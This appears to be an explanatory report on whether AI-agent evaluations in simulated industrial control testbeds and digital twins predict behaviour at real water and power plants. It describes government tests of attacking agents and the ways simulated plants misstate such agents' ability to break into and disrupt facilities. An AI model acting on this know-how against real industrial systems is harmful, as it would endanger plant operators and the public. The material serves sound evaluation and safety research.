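# How far AI agent evaluations in simulated industrial control systems transfer to real facilities

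## Industrial control systems and the simulated plants used for testing

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process such as water treatment, power distribution or chemical production. Researchers now test AI agents, which are AI models that choose actions and carry them out through software tools, in simulated versions of these systems. Some agents attack the simulated plant, and others run or defend it. Developers and governments use the scores to judge how dangerous a model is, and a plant owner might use them to decide whether to give an agent access to real equipment. Both uses depend on how much an agent's success or failure in a simulated plant reveals about how it would perform in a real one.

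Evaluations in simulated industrial control systems sometimes transfer very little to real facilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, in a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower. The model could not complete it, but AISI added that this does not necessarily show the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. Knowing what a plant consists of, and what simulations keep or leave out, helps explain AISI's caution.

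### The control loop

A simple industrial control system might keep a water tank filled to three metres. A sensor measures the water level, and a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer, compares the measurement with the target, known as the set point. The PLC then adjusts an actuator, here a motorised valve on the inlet pipe, opening it further if the level is low and closing it if the level is high. The sensor measures the new level, and the loop repeats. The US standards agency NIST uses the same scheme of sensor, controller, actuator and process in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or changes physical equipment.

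The controller is fast. According to Conti, Donadel and Turrin (2021), in *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research*, a PLC must read its inputs, run its logic and write its outputs within a few milliseconds, and manufacturers design it to do so continuously for ten to fifteen years or more. The water is slow. Its level *h* follows a simple balance, in which *A* is the floor area of the tank and the *q* terms are the flows in and out:

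A × dh/dt = q_in − q_out

Suppose the tank has a base of 10 square metres, the town draws 20 litres a second and the fully open valve lets in 50. If the valve sticks open, the level rises 3 millimetres a second and takes about five and a half minutes to cover the last metre to the rim. A wrong command that lasts one PLC cycle therefore has no noticeable effect, but the same command held for six minutes makes the tank overflow. A simulated plant uses an equation of this kind in place of real water.

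Real plants have many such loops, some of them nested. For example, the level loop might set the target for a second loop that controls the flow, instead of moving the valve itself. Slower supervisory loops run above the fast ones. According to NIST, cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. Operators monitor the loops through a human-machine interface, the control-room screen that shows measurements and alarms and lets them change set points.

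### From the office network to the safety system

Engineers usually describe the layers of an industrial site with the Purdue model, which numbers them upwards from the physical equipment. The table applies the model to the waterworks. Its right-hand column draws on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in six other countries.

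| Layer | At the waterworks | Typical or possible AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, email, planning | Language models and agents for office workflows; analysis of exported plant data |
| Buffer network between office and plant | A server that passes production figures to the office | None listed |
| Level 3: site operations | Years of stored level and flow readings | Predicting maintenance; recommendations to operators |
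| Level 2: supervisory software | Control-room screens and alarms | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| Level 1: controllers | The PLC that moves the inlet valve | Small pre-trained models on some newer controllers |
| Level 0: field devices | Level sensor, valve, pump | Source of data for training models |

The supervisory software at level 2 comes in two main forms. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) gathers readings from dispersed sites such as pumping stations or pipelines, often by polling each one every few seconds or every minute. A distributed control system does a similar job within a single site, such as a refinery.

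The Purdue scheme routes all traffic between office and plant through a buffer network. Conti and colleagues report that companies rarely follow this rule, because it is hard to implement or because they paid too little attention to security when building the site. The layers still matter for testing, because an intruder who starts at an office computer has to cross several of them before reaching a valve. The skills needed change along the way, from ordinary computer intrusion to an understanding of controllers and then of the physical process. A test that omits some of the layers therefore doesn't exercise all of these skills.

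A safety instrumented system sits alongside these layers. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers, and its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a preset limit. For the tank, that could mean a separate level switch that shuts a second valve before the water reaches the rim. Whether a wrong command causes a flood or a harmless shutdown can depend entirely on this system. NIST notes that engineers historically kept such systems physically and logically separate from the rest of the controls, although some newer designs let the two communicate. NIST also says they are typically used in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes, so a small waterworks may well not have one.

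### Why testers stay away from live plants

Plant owners almost never allow AI agents to be tested at real facilities, although that would be the most direct way to learn how they would behave there. One reason is that many industrial processes run continuously. NIST notes that operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and that rebooting a component, a standard fix in an office, may be unacceptable in a plant. In its guide, NIST tells owners never to test system changes on live operational equipment.

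Ordinary network traffic can disrupt industrial control systems. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a Sandia National Laboratories report, describes three cases. In the first, someone sent a routine query to see which devices were on a live control network, and a nine-foot robotic arm that had been on standby swung through 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of reach. In the second, a similar query, sent to take an inventory, froze a system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. In the third, a gas utility hired consultants to test its office network, but they strayed into the part connected to the pipeline controls and locked up those controls, and the utility could not send gas for four hours.

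Duggan attributes this fragility to old processors that overload easily, slow networks, and sloppy programming that goes unnoticed until a scanner sends a device unusual data. The cases are anecdotes from unnamed sites and are more than twenty years old. But industrial components commonly stay in service for ten to fifteen years, sometimes longer, and in its 2023 guide NIST still urges "extreme caution" with active scanning and recommends saving it for planned outages.

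Using an AI agent would probably make testing on a live plant riskier, since agents tend to probe, read the error and try again. An attacking agent adds further risk, because a successful attack could damage equipment or injure people. Duggan advised running the risky steps on a duplicate, development or test system, and researchers have mostly done so. The obvious way to check a simulated result is to repeat the test at the real plant and compare the two, but hardly anyone can responsibly do that with an attacking agent.

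### Kinds of testbed

A testbed is any environment that stands in for an industrial system in experiments. Conti and colleagues sort 61 testbeds into physical, virtual and hybrid types.

A physical testbed uses real controllers and networks to run a real process, usually at a reduced scale. The best-known example is SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Such testbeds have real sensor noise and delays, so testers don't need to simulate them. But they are expensive to build and maintain, and they restrict what testers can try. Some attacks would wreck the equipment, and even a harmless one can delay testing for hours if it empties a tank that has to be refilled.

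Virtual testbeds simulate the network, the controllers and the physical process entirely in software. *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (Alqahtani and Hammoudeh, 2026) describes one called the Cyber Agent Evaluation Testbed, which emulates power-grid and chemical-plant networks specifically to evaluate software agents. Conti and colleagues put the cost of all 21 virtual testbeds in their survey at under $500 each, against more than $10,000 for many of the physical ones. Testers can also reset a virtual plant after each run, which suits agents because their results vary from one attempt to the next. However, virtual testbeds are less realistic, since the simulated process is only as accurate as its equations.

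A hardware-in-the-loop set-up falls between the two, with real controllers connected to a simulated process. In the waterworks example, the PLC would be a real device with its own timing and quirks, but the level it reads would come from a computer solving the tank equation. Most hybrid testbeds follow some version of this idea, although Conti and colleagues call any otherwise virtual testbed "hybrid" if it includes at least one real industrial device. Surveys do not always use the same labels. Conti and colleagues classify the South Korean testbed HAI, a common source of data for research on detecting attacks, as physical, while Alqahtani and Hammoudeh classify it as hardware-in-the-loop.

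A digital twin is a model of one particular system, kept in step with it by data from that system. A twin of the waterworks would take in live readings from the actual tank and predict what the level should be, and a gap between prediction and measurement would suggest a fault or an intrusion. NIST describes twins mainly as detectors of this sort, but researchers use the term more loosely. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh compare twenty digital-twin platforms and class thirteen as purely virtual, though at least one of the thirteen synchronises with physical devices. Neither the class nor the name is therefore enough to establish whether a platform receives data from a real system, and a "digital twin" in a paper on AI agents may be an ordinary simulation that has never received a reading from a real plant.

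A cyber range is a simulated network in which participants carry out attacks or defences and are scored. The term describes how an environment is used more than how it is built. Most ranges for AI agents are virtual, but a range can contain real machinery. Computer Weekly reported that the training body SANS undertook to supply a working power-generation system, with real controllers and physical equipment, for 16 teams to defend under live attack in the sixteenth running of NATO's Locked Shields exercise.

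Fidelity means how closely a testbed reproduces the features that matter for a stated use, so these testbeds have no single ranking from worst to best. A virtual network with crude physics may be adequate for testing whether an agent can get from an office computer to the control-room software, but useless for testing whether it could overfill a tank.

### Two reasons for testing agents

Some tests measure what a model could do as an attacker. AI developers and government institutes run them to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Other tests, of interest to plant owners, assess whether an agent can be trusted to operate or defend a plant.

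Testing an AI agent as an attacker requires different evidence from testing it as a plant operator. An attacker may need to succeed only once, so a model that breaks into a realistic range in one attempt out of ten is already a concern. An operator that floods the floor even once in a thousand shifts is useless. Trusting an agent to operate a plant therefore requires evidence from long runs and rare events (a stuck valve, a failed sensor, two alarms at once), which a short test can easily miss.

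Errors in the testbed also make one of the two judgements too cautious and the other not cautious enough. If the simulated plant has weaker defences and more reliable valves than the real one, evaluators will overestimate both the danger from an attacking agent and the reliability of an operating agent. The first mistake leads to unnecessary caution, but the second could cause a flood. If the simulation is harder than reality, perhaps because a software bug blocks a route that would be open at a real site, evaluators will underestimate the danger from an attacking agent, while the owner will only miss out on an operating agent that would have worked.

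Defending agents belong with the operators, although their work resembles the attackers'. A defender that isolates a suspicious controller may stop an intrusion but also stop the pump that the controller runs. NIST's rule for human defenders is that any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable, and there is no obvious reason to exempt software. CISA and its partners go further, saying that language models in general "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments.

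### Construct validity, external validity and transfer

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If an agent enters a range labeled industrial through the office network and never gets beyond that network, its score reflects its skill with office computers and does not measure what it would do with a PLC.

External validity is whether a result holds outside the conditions of the test. AISI also ran Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the model completed in three of ten attempts. Infosecurity Magazine, in *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, quoted the institute's conclusion that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended enterprise systems on its own, once it had access to the network. Each of those qualifiers matches a condition of the test, so the conclusion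 does not extend to well-defended companies.

Transfer is the degree to which a result from a testbed also holds at a real facility. It can vary between results from the same testbed and between kinds of plant. Suppose an agent keeps a simulated tank at three metres for a thousand hours. Whether it could do the same at a real waterworks depends partly on whether the real valve sticks and lags the way the simulated one does.

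## How testbed fidelity is described and measured

Testbed fidelity can be measured, for example by comparing how simulated and real valves stick and lag, but papers seldom report such measurements. Most papers either don't discuss fidelity or support their claims about it with a label, a standard or the builders' own experience. The few numerical checks cover small parts of the system.

### What the surveys found

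Holm, Karresand and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey of Industrial Control System Testbeds*, reviewed 30 research testbeds and found no discussion of fidelity for 19 of them. The builders of another seven justified their testbeds' fidelity by reference to real systems. Some had data from working installations, but one team relied on "discussions with some industry partners" and its own experience. The remaining four teams followed published standards.

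Only two of the 30 teams gave figures that others could use to check their work. Reaves and Morris, at Mississippi State University, reported eleven measures of network traffic, including packet size and the interval between messages, for Modbus, a common industrial protocol. They also attacked simulated components and compared the results with those of attacks on real ones. Siaterlis and Genge measured whether their simulations ran fast enough.

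The physical process got the least attention. Only 12 of the 30 teams explained how they had represented it, and all 12 had simulated it. Whether a simulation is adequate depends on its purpose. Holm and colleagues consider simulated controllers adequate for most uses but not for finding flaws in software or hardware, because a simulated PLC does not run the real device's code. If an AI agent finds no flaw in a simulated PLC, that is therefore only weak evidence about the real device.

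Testbed builders also have trouble recording the plant they want to copy. Holm and colleagues cite an Iowa State University study that tried to do this with standard IT audit tools. The tools worked well on Windows computers but poorly on PLCs, and one scanner failed to identify 53 of the network's 157 open ports. A team that relied on such tools would probably copy a site's office systems more accurately than its control systems.

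In their 2021 survey, Conti and colleagues name fidelity as one of four requirements for a useful testbed, along with repeatability, accurate measurement and safe execution. Their comparison table lists each testbed's sector, licence and cost, and whether the process is real or simulated, but has no column for fidelity. They also note that companies keep their network layouts, devices and software versions secret, partly to avoid attracting attackers. This secrecy makes a realistic testbed harder to build and leaves outsiders with little to check it against.

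Alqahtani and Hammoudeh rate fidelity by type of testbed, not by measurement. They define "high" as real industrial hardware or a hardware-in-the-loop set-up, "medium" as a realistic virtual environment and "low" as a simplified simulation. Of the 24 testbeds in their table, 16 are high, eight are medium and none is low. The ratings do not always follow the definitions. They rate the Cyber Agent Evaluation Testbed "high" although it is entirely virtual, and a physical testbed at Sam Houston State University "medium". A "high" rating in this table is therefore not evidence that an agent's score would transfer to a real facility.

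In 2015, Holm and colleagues asked for a standard framework for analysing fidelity. Eleven years later, Alqahtani and Hammoudeh report that there is still no standard way to evaluate industrial security tools, since each study uses its own data, attacks and metrics. They add that simulations poorly reproduce hardware behaviour, communication delays and unexpected situations, and that most testbeds include only a few of the many devices found in industry.

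### What makes a testbed credible

In *Design Considerations for Building Credible Security Testbeds*, Ani, Watson and colleagues (2019) examine what would justify confidence in a testbed as a representation of a real system for a stated use. Fidelity is only one of the things they look for. They reviewed 41 articles and held a workshop with 16 people from research and policy.

They conclude that a testbed's credibility depends partly on the expertise of the people who build and run it, and on whether those people set clear objectives beforehand. It also depends on how much of an industrial system the testbed covers (the control centre, communications, field devices and physical process), on its mix of real and simulated parts, and on operating characteristics such as fidelity and repeatability. The last factor is evaluation, which they divide into three stages.

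*Verification* checks that the builders made what they specified, for example that the software for the simulated water tank solves the tank equation correctly. *Validation* checks that the specification matches reality closely enough for the intended use. A correctly coded tank equation would still fail validation if the real tank had an overflow pipe that the equation left out. *Accreditation* is an official decision that the testbed is acceptable for a particular purpose, a step also used for flight simulators.

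Converted from percentages into numbers of articles, their results look like this:

| Evidence for the testbed | Articles out of 41 |
|---|---|
| None mentioned | 23 |
| Comparison with standards or reference models | 8 |
| Comparison with the builders' own requirements | 6 |
| Comparison with earlier work | 2 |
| Comparison with an architecture given without a reference | 1 |
| Comparison with a real industrial control system | 1 |

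None of the 41 testbeds was accredited. Ani and colleagues count comparison with a standard as a form of validation, which seems too lenient, because a testbed can contain every component in NIST's guide and still have a valve that closes ten times too fast.

The larger difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that credibility depends partly on who is judging. Thorough documentation from a respected laboratory can make an inaccurate simulation seem accurate. They would give more weight to an evaluation by independent reviewers than to one by the builders, and the most weight to one by a public institution or standards body. Their criteria work well as a list of questions for a testbed's builders, but a testbed could satisfy most of them without anyone having compared it with a real plant.

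### One fidelity level for several properties

Bhattacharya, Hyder and Govindarasu (2022) turn such criteria into a maturity model, *ICS-CTM2*, in which a testbed reaches higher levels by meeting more requirements. They adapted it from a tool that US electric utilities use to assess their own cybersecurity. ICS-CTM2 rates a testbed from 0 to 3 in each of five domains: architecture, fidelity, scale, cost and application.

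A testbed's fidelity level depends mainly on its process, protocol and infrastructure. Level 1 requires these to be simulated, level 2 hybrid and level 3 physical. The components are not rated separately. A testbed must meet every criterion for a level to earn it, so missing one criterion can keep the overall score low.

PowerCyber, a power-grid testbed at Iowa State University, has an overall fidelity level of 2, but anyone using that score would need the results on the separate criteria more. The testbed meets the level 3 criteria for a physical industrial protocol and physical supervisory controllers, but not those for a physical process or physical field devices. A test of whether an agent can read and send control messages on PowerCyber could be fairly realistic, because the protocol is real. An agent that tries to destabilise the grid is acting on a substitute for a fully physical grid,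 so the result depends on how good the substitute is.

Even the facts behind such ratings can be uncertain. Conti and colleagues list PowerCyber as a physical testbed with a real process. ICS-CTM2 is probably more reliable on this point, since Govindarasu co-wrote both it and a description of PowerCyber. But ICS-CTM2 gives SWaT, the Singapore plant that treats real water with real pumps, a fidelity level of only 1. The reason is unclear because PowerCyber is the only testbed for which Bhattacharya and colleagues publish the full list of criteria met. The scheme may suit wholly physical plants badly, because its lower levels list simulated and hybrid parts as criteria.

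### Comparing traces from the model and the plant

A more direct check is to run the model and the plant side by side and compare their traces, the series of readings that each produces over time. Engineers start both from the same state, give both the same commands and record the same variable at the same moments. They can then summarise the differences as a root-mean-square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ − pᵢ)² ]

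Here *n* is the number of readings, *mᵢ* is the model's value at reading *i* and *pᵢ* is the plant's. Suppose the real tank's levels are 3.00, 3.02, 3.04 and 3.01 metres, and the model's are 3.01, 3.00, 3.06 and 3.01. The differences are 1, −2, 2 and 0 centimetres. Their squares add up to 9, the mean square is 2.25, and the RMSE is 1.5 centimetres.

An average of this kind can hide a rare but dangerous error. A model that is 2 centimetres off at each of 100 readings has an RMSE of 2 centimetres, and so does a model that is exactly right 99 times and 20 centimetres off once. The second model may be better for routine control but much worse for safety, because the 20-centimetre error could occur just as the water passes the limit that triggers a shutdown. Reporting the largest error as well would reveal the difference.

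A delay alone can produce an error. With the inlet valve stuck open, the water in the example tank rises 3 millimetres a second, so a model that reproduces the rise perfectly but 30 seconds late is wrong by 9 centimetres throughout. Some researchers use dynamic time warping, which can match a reading in one trace to an earlier or later reading in the other, so the delay adds little to the measured error. For models that simulate physics, *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) favours comparing readings taken at the same moment, because the behaviour during a change matters as well as the overall shape. That seems right for a testbed in which the outcome may depend on whether the agent or the safety system acts first.

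Feedback control can hide errors in a model. For example, a programmable logic controller (PLC) may hold the water level near three metres in both the model and the plant. The two level traces may then agree closely even if the simulated valve lets through twice as much water as the real one at the same opening, because the PLC opens the simulated valve less. Engineers would have to compare valve positions or switch off the automatic control to notice the error.

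A testbed that matches the real plant in one condition may not match it in another. *Subtrace-Conditional Validation of Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) notes that the distribution of a system's outputs can depend on the time, the state of the system and the actions taken. A match with readings from a quiet night, when the tank is at its set point, is little evidence of a match on a busy morning, and even less of a match during an attack that fills the tank to the rim. Most of a plant's records come from normal operation, but a test of an attacking agent mainly involves abnormal operation, so trace comparison is likely to give the weakest evidence about the conditions that matter most to the test.

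### Timing, repeated attacks and expert judgement

Some industrial equipment treats late data as a fault. Holm and colleagues give the example of Swedish railways, where the system closes a stretch of track to trains if more than 15 seconds pass between readings from its trackside computer. Protective relays on a power grid have only a few milliseconds to act. A simulation that runs too slowly can therefore trigger failures that would not happen in the real system, or miss failures that would.

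Siaterlis and Genge tested whether models of seven physical processes could run fast enough to deliver their values on time. Six could. The seventh, a standard model of a power grid with 118 connection points, had to finish its calculation within 24 milliseconds but took 155. A simulation that passes this test may still deliver wrong values.

For networks, *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) sets out a fuller procedure:

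1. Choose the measures that matter for the intended use, such as delay or packet loss, and set a tolerance for each.
2. Run the same test at the same time on the real network and on its simulated copy.
3. Decide in advance which runs count as failures.
4. Collect the data with a single script and log every command.
5. Compare the distributions and report whether each measure falls within its tolerance.

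Setting the tolerances first stops builders from deciding afterwards that whatever error they found was acceptable. Comparing distributions also helps, because two networks can have the same median delay while one occasionally stalls for a second. But the procedure requires a physical network to test, and it leaves out the process the network controls.

Repeating the same attack on real and simulated parts, as Reaves and Morris did, comes closer to what is needed to evaluate an attacking agent because it compares outcomes directly. But it covers only the attacks that someone thought to repeat, and a capable agent may well find another route, including one that exists only in the simulation.

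Expert judgement can catch errors that metrics would miss. An operator might notice that a simulated control room has no alarms, or that the pumps are connected in a way no real waterworks would use. Experts are less able to tell by eye whether a simulated valve is 10% too fast, and someone who knows one plant well may not know how much others differ. Their approval is hard for anyone else to check unless they record what they examined and what they would have rejected.

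### SCASS and the EPIC power testbed

The Electric Power and Intelligent Control testbed (EPIC), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is a small working power system. It opened in May 2017, according to *Electric Power and Intelligent Control (EPIC)* by iTrust, the university's security centre. It has generation, transmission, microgrid and smart-home sections, and it can supply power to SWaT and another water testbed on the same site. The 155-millisecond result comes from Siaterlis and Genge's testbed in Italy, which is also called EPIC, and does not apply to the one in Singapore.

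Two groups have reproduced the Singapore testbed. Kandasamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *EPICTWIN*, built a fully virtual version at the same university. They simulated the electrical equipment in real time, replaced the controllers with virtual machines and kept the original protocols. d'Ambrosio, Capodagli and colleagues (2025), in *SCASS*, built a hybrid version at the University of Naples that fits in a small cabinet. Four real PLCs, one for each section of EPIC, control ten virtual devices that stand in for the devices that operate EPIC's circuit breakers.

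SCASS copies EPIC's layout and its chain of command, in which the control-room software sends commands to a central controller, which sends commands to the four PLCs. D'Ambrosio and colleagues simulate no physical process, so when an attacker opens a breaker, a value changes in software with no effect on generator load or voltage. They also leave out the meters and use Modbus in place of EPIC's family of protocols, which includes a type of message for urgent alerts that typically arrives within 4 milliseconds.

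D'Ambrosio and colleagues evaluated SCASS in three ways, including two comparisons with other testbeds. In one, they compared it component by component with EPICTWIN, listing for example which parts each group had built as virtual machines and which as real devices. This showed how the two copies of EPIC were built, but used no readings from EPIC itself. In the other, they scored SCASS and 12 other hybrid testbeds on a checklist of features. The "domain fidelity" score depends on whether a testbed contains real devices and how much detail its builders have published about the hardware, so better documentation can raise the score.

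Finally, the team carried out two successful attacks on SCASS. One relied on weaknesses they had put there, including outdated software and an unchanged default password. The attacks show that SCASS can host a realistic exercise in several stages. The team did not try them on EPIC, so the results don't show whether they would work there.

Together these comparisons show that a cheap, open-source cabinet can reproduce the arrangement of EPIC's controllers, but the team compared no traces or timings from the two systems, so it is not established that SCASS behaves like EPIC. The team claims "high fidelity" in the paper's abstract, but later acknowledges that domain fidelity is limited and leaves formal checks of the simulated process for future work.

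Even if SCASS matched EPIC perfectly, it would still differ from a working grid, because EPIC does. EPIC's generators run on electric motors that draw power from the mains, a voltage regulator represents the supply from a transmission system, and the loads are laboratory loads. Applying a result from SCASS to a power company would require evidence that SCASS behaves like EPIC in the relevant respects and separate evidence that EPIC behaves like that company's network. An error at either step would invalidate the inference.

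### Validating a digital twin

A digital twin has to meet a stricter standard than a generic simulation, because its users expect it to predict what one particular plant will do. *Energy-Driven Evaluation of Network Digital Twinning Applied to mmWave Beam Management* (2026), a study of twins for radio networks, uses a definition of fidelity that covers the twin's level of abstraction, the parameters it includes and its accuracy. For a waterworks, the level of abstraction determines whether the twin represents every pipe or only the tank, and the parameters might include valve friction. An RMSE measures only accuracy, and only for the variables that someone chose to compare.

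The radio study checks whether the twin and the physical measurements lead to the same choices. It takes the best *k* options according to each and calculates the proportion they share. If four of the five pumps whose failure would do most harm were the same in a twin and a real waterworks, the score would be 0.8. This measure suits a twin used to support decisions, but it doesn't show how serious the disagreement over the fifth pump is.

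A digital twin's errors stay small when it is updated with plant readings every minute. In a test of an attacking agent, the twin has to run without these updates, because nobody will carry out the agent's commands on the real equipment. Small errors can then build up for hours. A good record in daily monitoring would therefore not be enough to validate the twin for such a test. Engineers would need to validate it over runs as long as the planned test, without corrections from live data.

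They would also need to repeat the validation as valves wear, pumps get replaced and operators adjust set points. A twin that matched the waterworks in January may no longer match it in June, even if the twin's code hasn't changed.

A useful twin also estimates its uncertainty. In the earlier example of the tank with its valve stuck open, suppose engineers know the valve's full flow of 50 litres a second only to within 5%. After the town draws its 20 litres a second, between 27.5 and 32.5 litres a second stay in the tank, so the last metre takes between 308 and 364 seconds to fill. If the twin reported only the central figure of 333 seconds, an operator who needs 320 seconds to reach a hand valve would appear to have enough time, but the range shows that the tank may overflow first. Engineers can also check whether the true value falls inside the twin's 95% ranges about 95% of the time.

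All of these checks need measurements from outside the simulation. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) reports a simulated task of sorting and placing instruments in which an average of 97.5% of placements passed checks made inside the simulation. The paper warns that several checks may accept the same wrong result if they share a biased model. Similarly, checks that rely on a plant's digital twin could all accept an agent's wrong action if the twin is inaccurate.

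None of the surveys counts how many published security twins come with this sort of evidence, so the proportion is unknown. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh rate digital twins as a class "very high" for realism, above testbeds. Their table of twenty security twins lists each one's domain, purpose and capabilities, but not whether anyone validated it or estimated its uncertainty. The closest available figure comes from Ani and colleagues, who found one comparison with a real control system in 41 articles. Those articles cover security testbeds in general and were published no later than 2018.

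## Where simulated plants differ from working ones

Few builders have compared a testbed with a working plant, so evaluators mostly have to judge from the known differences whether an agent's score would transfer. Each difference can make the score too high, meaning the agent would do worse at the real plant than in the simulation, or too low, meaning it would do better. The same difference can make the score too high for an attacking agent and too low for an operating agent, or the reverse.

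### SIMPLE-ICS and its stock factory

Some designers leave out physical detail on purpose. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (Pramadi, Spyridopoulos and Kumar, 2026) describes SIMPLE-ICS, a virtual industrial company built at Cardiff University to study long, multi-stage intrusions. It runs on 51 virtual machines. The office side is elaborate, with mail servers, a login system containing deliberate weaknesses, and scripted employees who browse the web and sometimes open malicious attachments. The factory side consists of two ready-made scenes from the commercial simulator Factory I/O, one that makes metal lids and one that sorts boxes by weight.

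The team wanted to study how intruders move through a company's networks and how early a defence could catch them, which they argue doesn't require accurate data from a physical process. Real equipment would also have made the testbed too expensive for many researchers, whereas anyone with the simulator can load the same two scenes. They accept that real devices are better for some research, such as detecting anomalies in plant readings, and warn that an oversimplified simulated plant may lack realistic interactions and so miss critical data.

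To validate SIMPLE-ICS, Pramadi and colleagues checked that it recorded each stage of an attack and that they could repeat the attack. They claim "high realism" for its process behaviour but did not compare it with a real factory. Leaving out that comparison is sensible for their purpose, but it would be a bad choice for estimating whether an agent could damage a factory. Their attacker was a scripted tool, but a test of an AI agent on SIMPLE-ICS would have the same strengths and gaps.

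### The physical process

Simulated processes tend to be simple and to behave the same way every time. Even some testbeds with real hardware have very little physical process to control. *KYPO4INDUSTRY* (Čeleda, Vykopal and colleagues, 2020) describes a teaching testbed at Masaryk University in which lights, a small heating element and a motor stand in for a plant. Working plants have noisy sensors, worn valves and processes that affect one another. According to NIST, predicting the physical effects of a command often takes experts in the particular process as well as experts in control systems.

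Suppose the agent operating the water tank has to notice that the inlet valve has stuck open. The level rises 3 millimetres a second, and with a perfect simulated sensor the rise is visible in the next reading. If a real sensor's readings scatter by about 2 centimetres, the agent might have to wait for a rise of 6 centimetres to be confident, which takes 20 seconds. A worn valve adds to the difficulty because it may not move after several small corrections and then jump. If an agent has only controlled a simulated tank without these faults, its score will probably be higher than it would be on a real one.

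A simulation could overstate or understate the damage an attacking agent would do at a real plant. Simulated equipment is predictable, which makes it easier to produce a chosen effect and raises the agent's score. But real plants have connections that a simulation leaves out, and damage can spread through them. In an example from NIST, a failed microwave link on a power grid could take a large generating unit offline and start a chain of blackouts that reaches refineries and water treatment plants. A testbed with a single power station and no connected facilities would record only the first failure.

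### Controllers and timing

The controllers in SIMPLE-ICS are open-source programs running on ordinary Linux desktops. Čeleda and colleagues use physical controllers, but these also run Linux and contain a Raspberry Pi, a cheap general-purpose computer. Many working controllers instead have proprietary operating systems and little spare memory. NIST adds that many industrial systems may lack encryption, error logging or password protection.

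An attacking agent's score in a simulation may overstate or understate how well it would do against a real plant. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about Linux, so a simulated controller that runs Linux may be easier for an agent to analyze than a real device whose manual only the vendor's customers receive. The simulated controller may also be harder to attack, because it has better protection than the real device or lacks a flaw in the real device's code.

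Simulated controllers also withstand clumsy probing that real ones might not. SIMPLE-ICS used at most 37.9% of its processor capacity during an attack, which left plenty of room for extra traffic. Sabin (2026) reports in the Axios article *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that even a failed attack could disrupt a real plant. A test might therefore give an agent no points for probing that would have stopped a real plant. That stoppage would also be a failure for an intruder who wanted to stay hidden, and some real attacks have failed this way.

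Timing matters more to operating agents. Pramadi and colleagues acknowledge that their software components may not reproduce all the timing and physical limits of industrial hardware. They measured an average delay of 1.29 milliseconds between machines on the plant network, with no lost packets even under stress. They call this well within acceptable bounds, but also say that safety-critical operations typically need responses in under a millisecond. Real plants may use radio or satellite links, where delays and lost messages are harder to avoid.

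The agent also takes time to respond. If a simulation pauses while a language model works out its next action, the delay has no effect on the simulated process. At the real waterworks, if the model took a minute to respond while the valve was stuck open, the water in the tank would rise another 18 centimetres. A test that pauses the simulation will make an operating agent's score too high wherever the process changes faster than the agent can respond.

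### Small networks and real ones

Measurements of working networks are scarce. *From Power to Water* (Ortiz, Rosso and colleagues, 2024) analysed traffic from three of them. The first, at a wastewater plant for about 650,000 people in an American city, has 58 PLCs, 16 other field devices and 15 operator stations. By comparison, SIMPLE-ICS has two simulated PLCs. The second network connects the control centre of a gas distribution system in a European metropolitan area to 155 remote units, which collect readings and carry out commands on site. The third uses 38 remote units at 23 sites to monitor and control a power grid that serves around 40 million people.

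SIMPLE-ICS is also more segmented than the wastewater plant. Its designers followed published guidelines, with two firewalls, a buffer network between office and plant, and a single guarded entry point for engineers. They also divided the plant network into zones. Ortiz and colleagues found that the wastewater plant's control network was "mostly flat", with control-room computers and field devices on the same segment. An intruder who reached that network would meet fewer internal barriers than one in SIMPLE-ICS. An attacking agent's score on a testbed that follows the guidelines can therefore understate how well it would do in a less segmented plant.

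A larger network, by contrast, probably makes an agent's task harder. An agent can examine two controllers one by one, but with 155 remote units it has far more chances to misunderstand the plant. An operating agent has the same problem and must also cope with devices that fail or drop off the network while it is working, so its score on a small network is likely to be too high.

### Old equipment and site-specific engineering

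An attacking agent may find a real plant easier to break into than a testbed but harder to control once inside. Breaking in may be easier mainly because real plants have older equipment and software. Ani and colleagues note that insecure old equipment can run beside modern replacements. Owners are slow to install security updates because they and the vendor have to test each one and then wait for a planned outage. NIST reports that many plants use operating system versions that no longer receive updates. An agent that fails against an up-to-date simulated computer might therefore succeed against an older one in a real plant.

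Testers often compensate by planting weaknesses, as the SIMPLE-ICS team did in its login system. This can make a simulated plant easier to attack than a real one. Planted weaknesses tend to be well known, and testers make sure that they let an attacker get further into the system, whereas a weakness in a real office computer may not.

Site-specific engineering makes the later stages harder. Plants often have custom applications, and only one vendor may be able to service them. Ortiz and colleagues found two proprietary protocols in the wastewater plant's control room and two in the gas network that they could not identify. SIMPLE-ICS uses protocols with public specifications. Plant records may also be incomplete, and the Iowa State study showed that automatic tools do not always fill the gaps.

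At a real waterworks, a value labelled "level 2" might refer to the main tank, a second tank or one that the owner removed years ago. It might be in metres, per cent or raw sensor voltage. An experienced engineer at the plant knows which, but an agent, like a new employee, has to work it out. In a testbed, the label usually means what it appears to mean. Pramadi and colleagues also used stock factory scenes and published their configuration files, so later models could have seen both in training. These differences tend to make scores too high for both operating and attacking agents.

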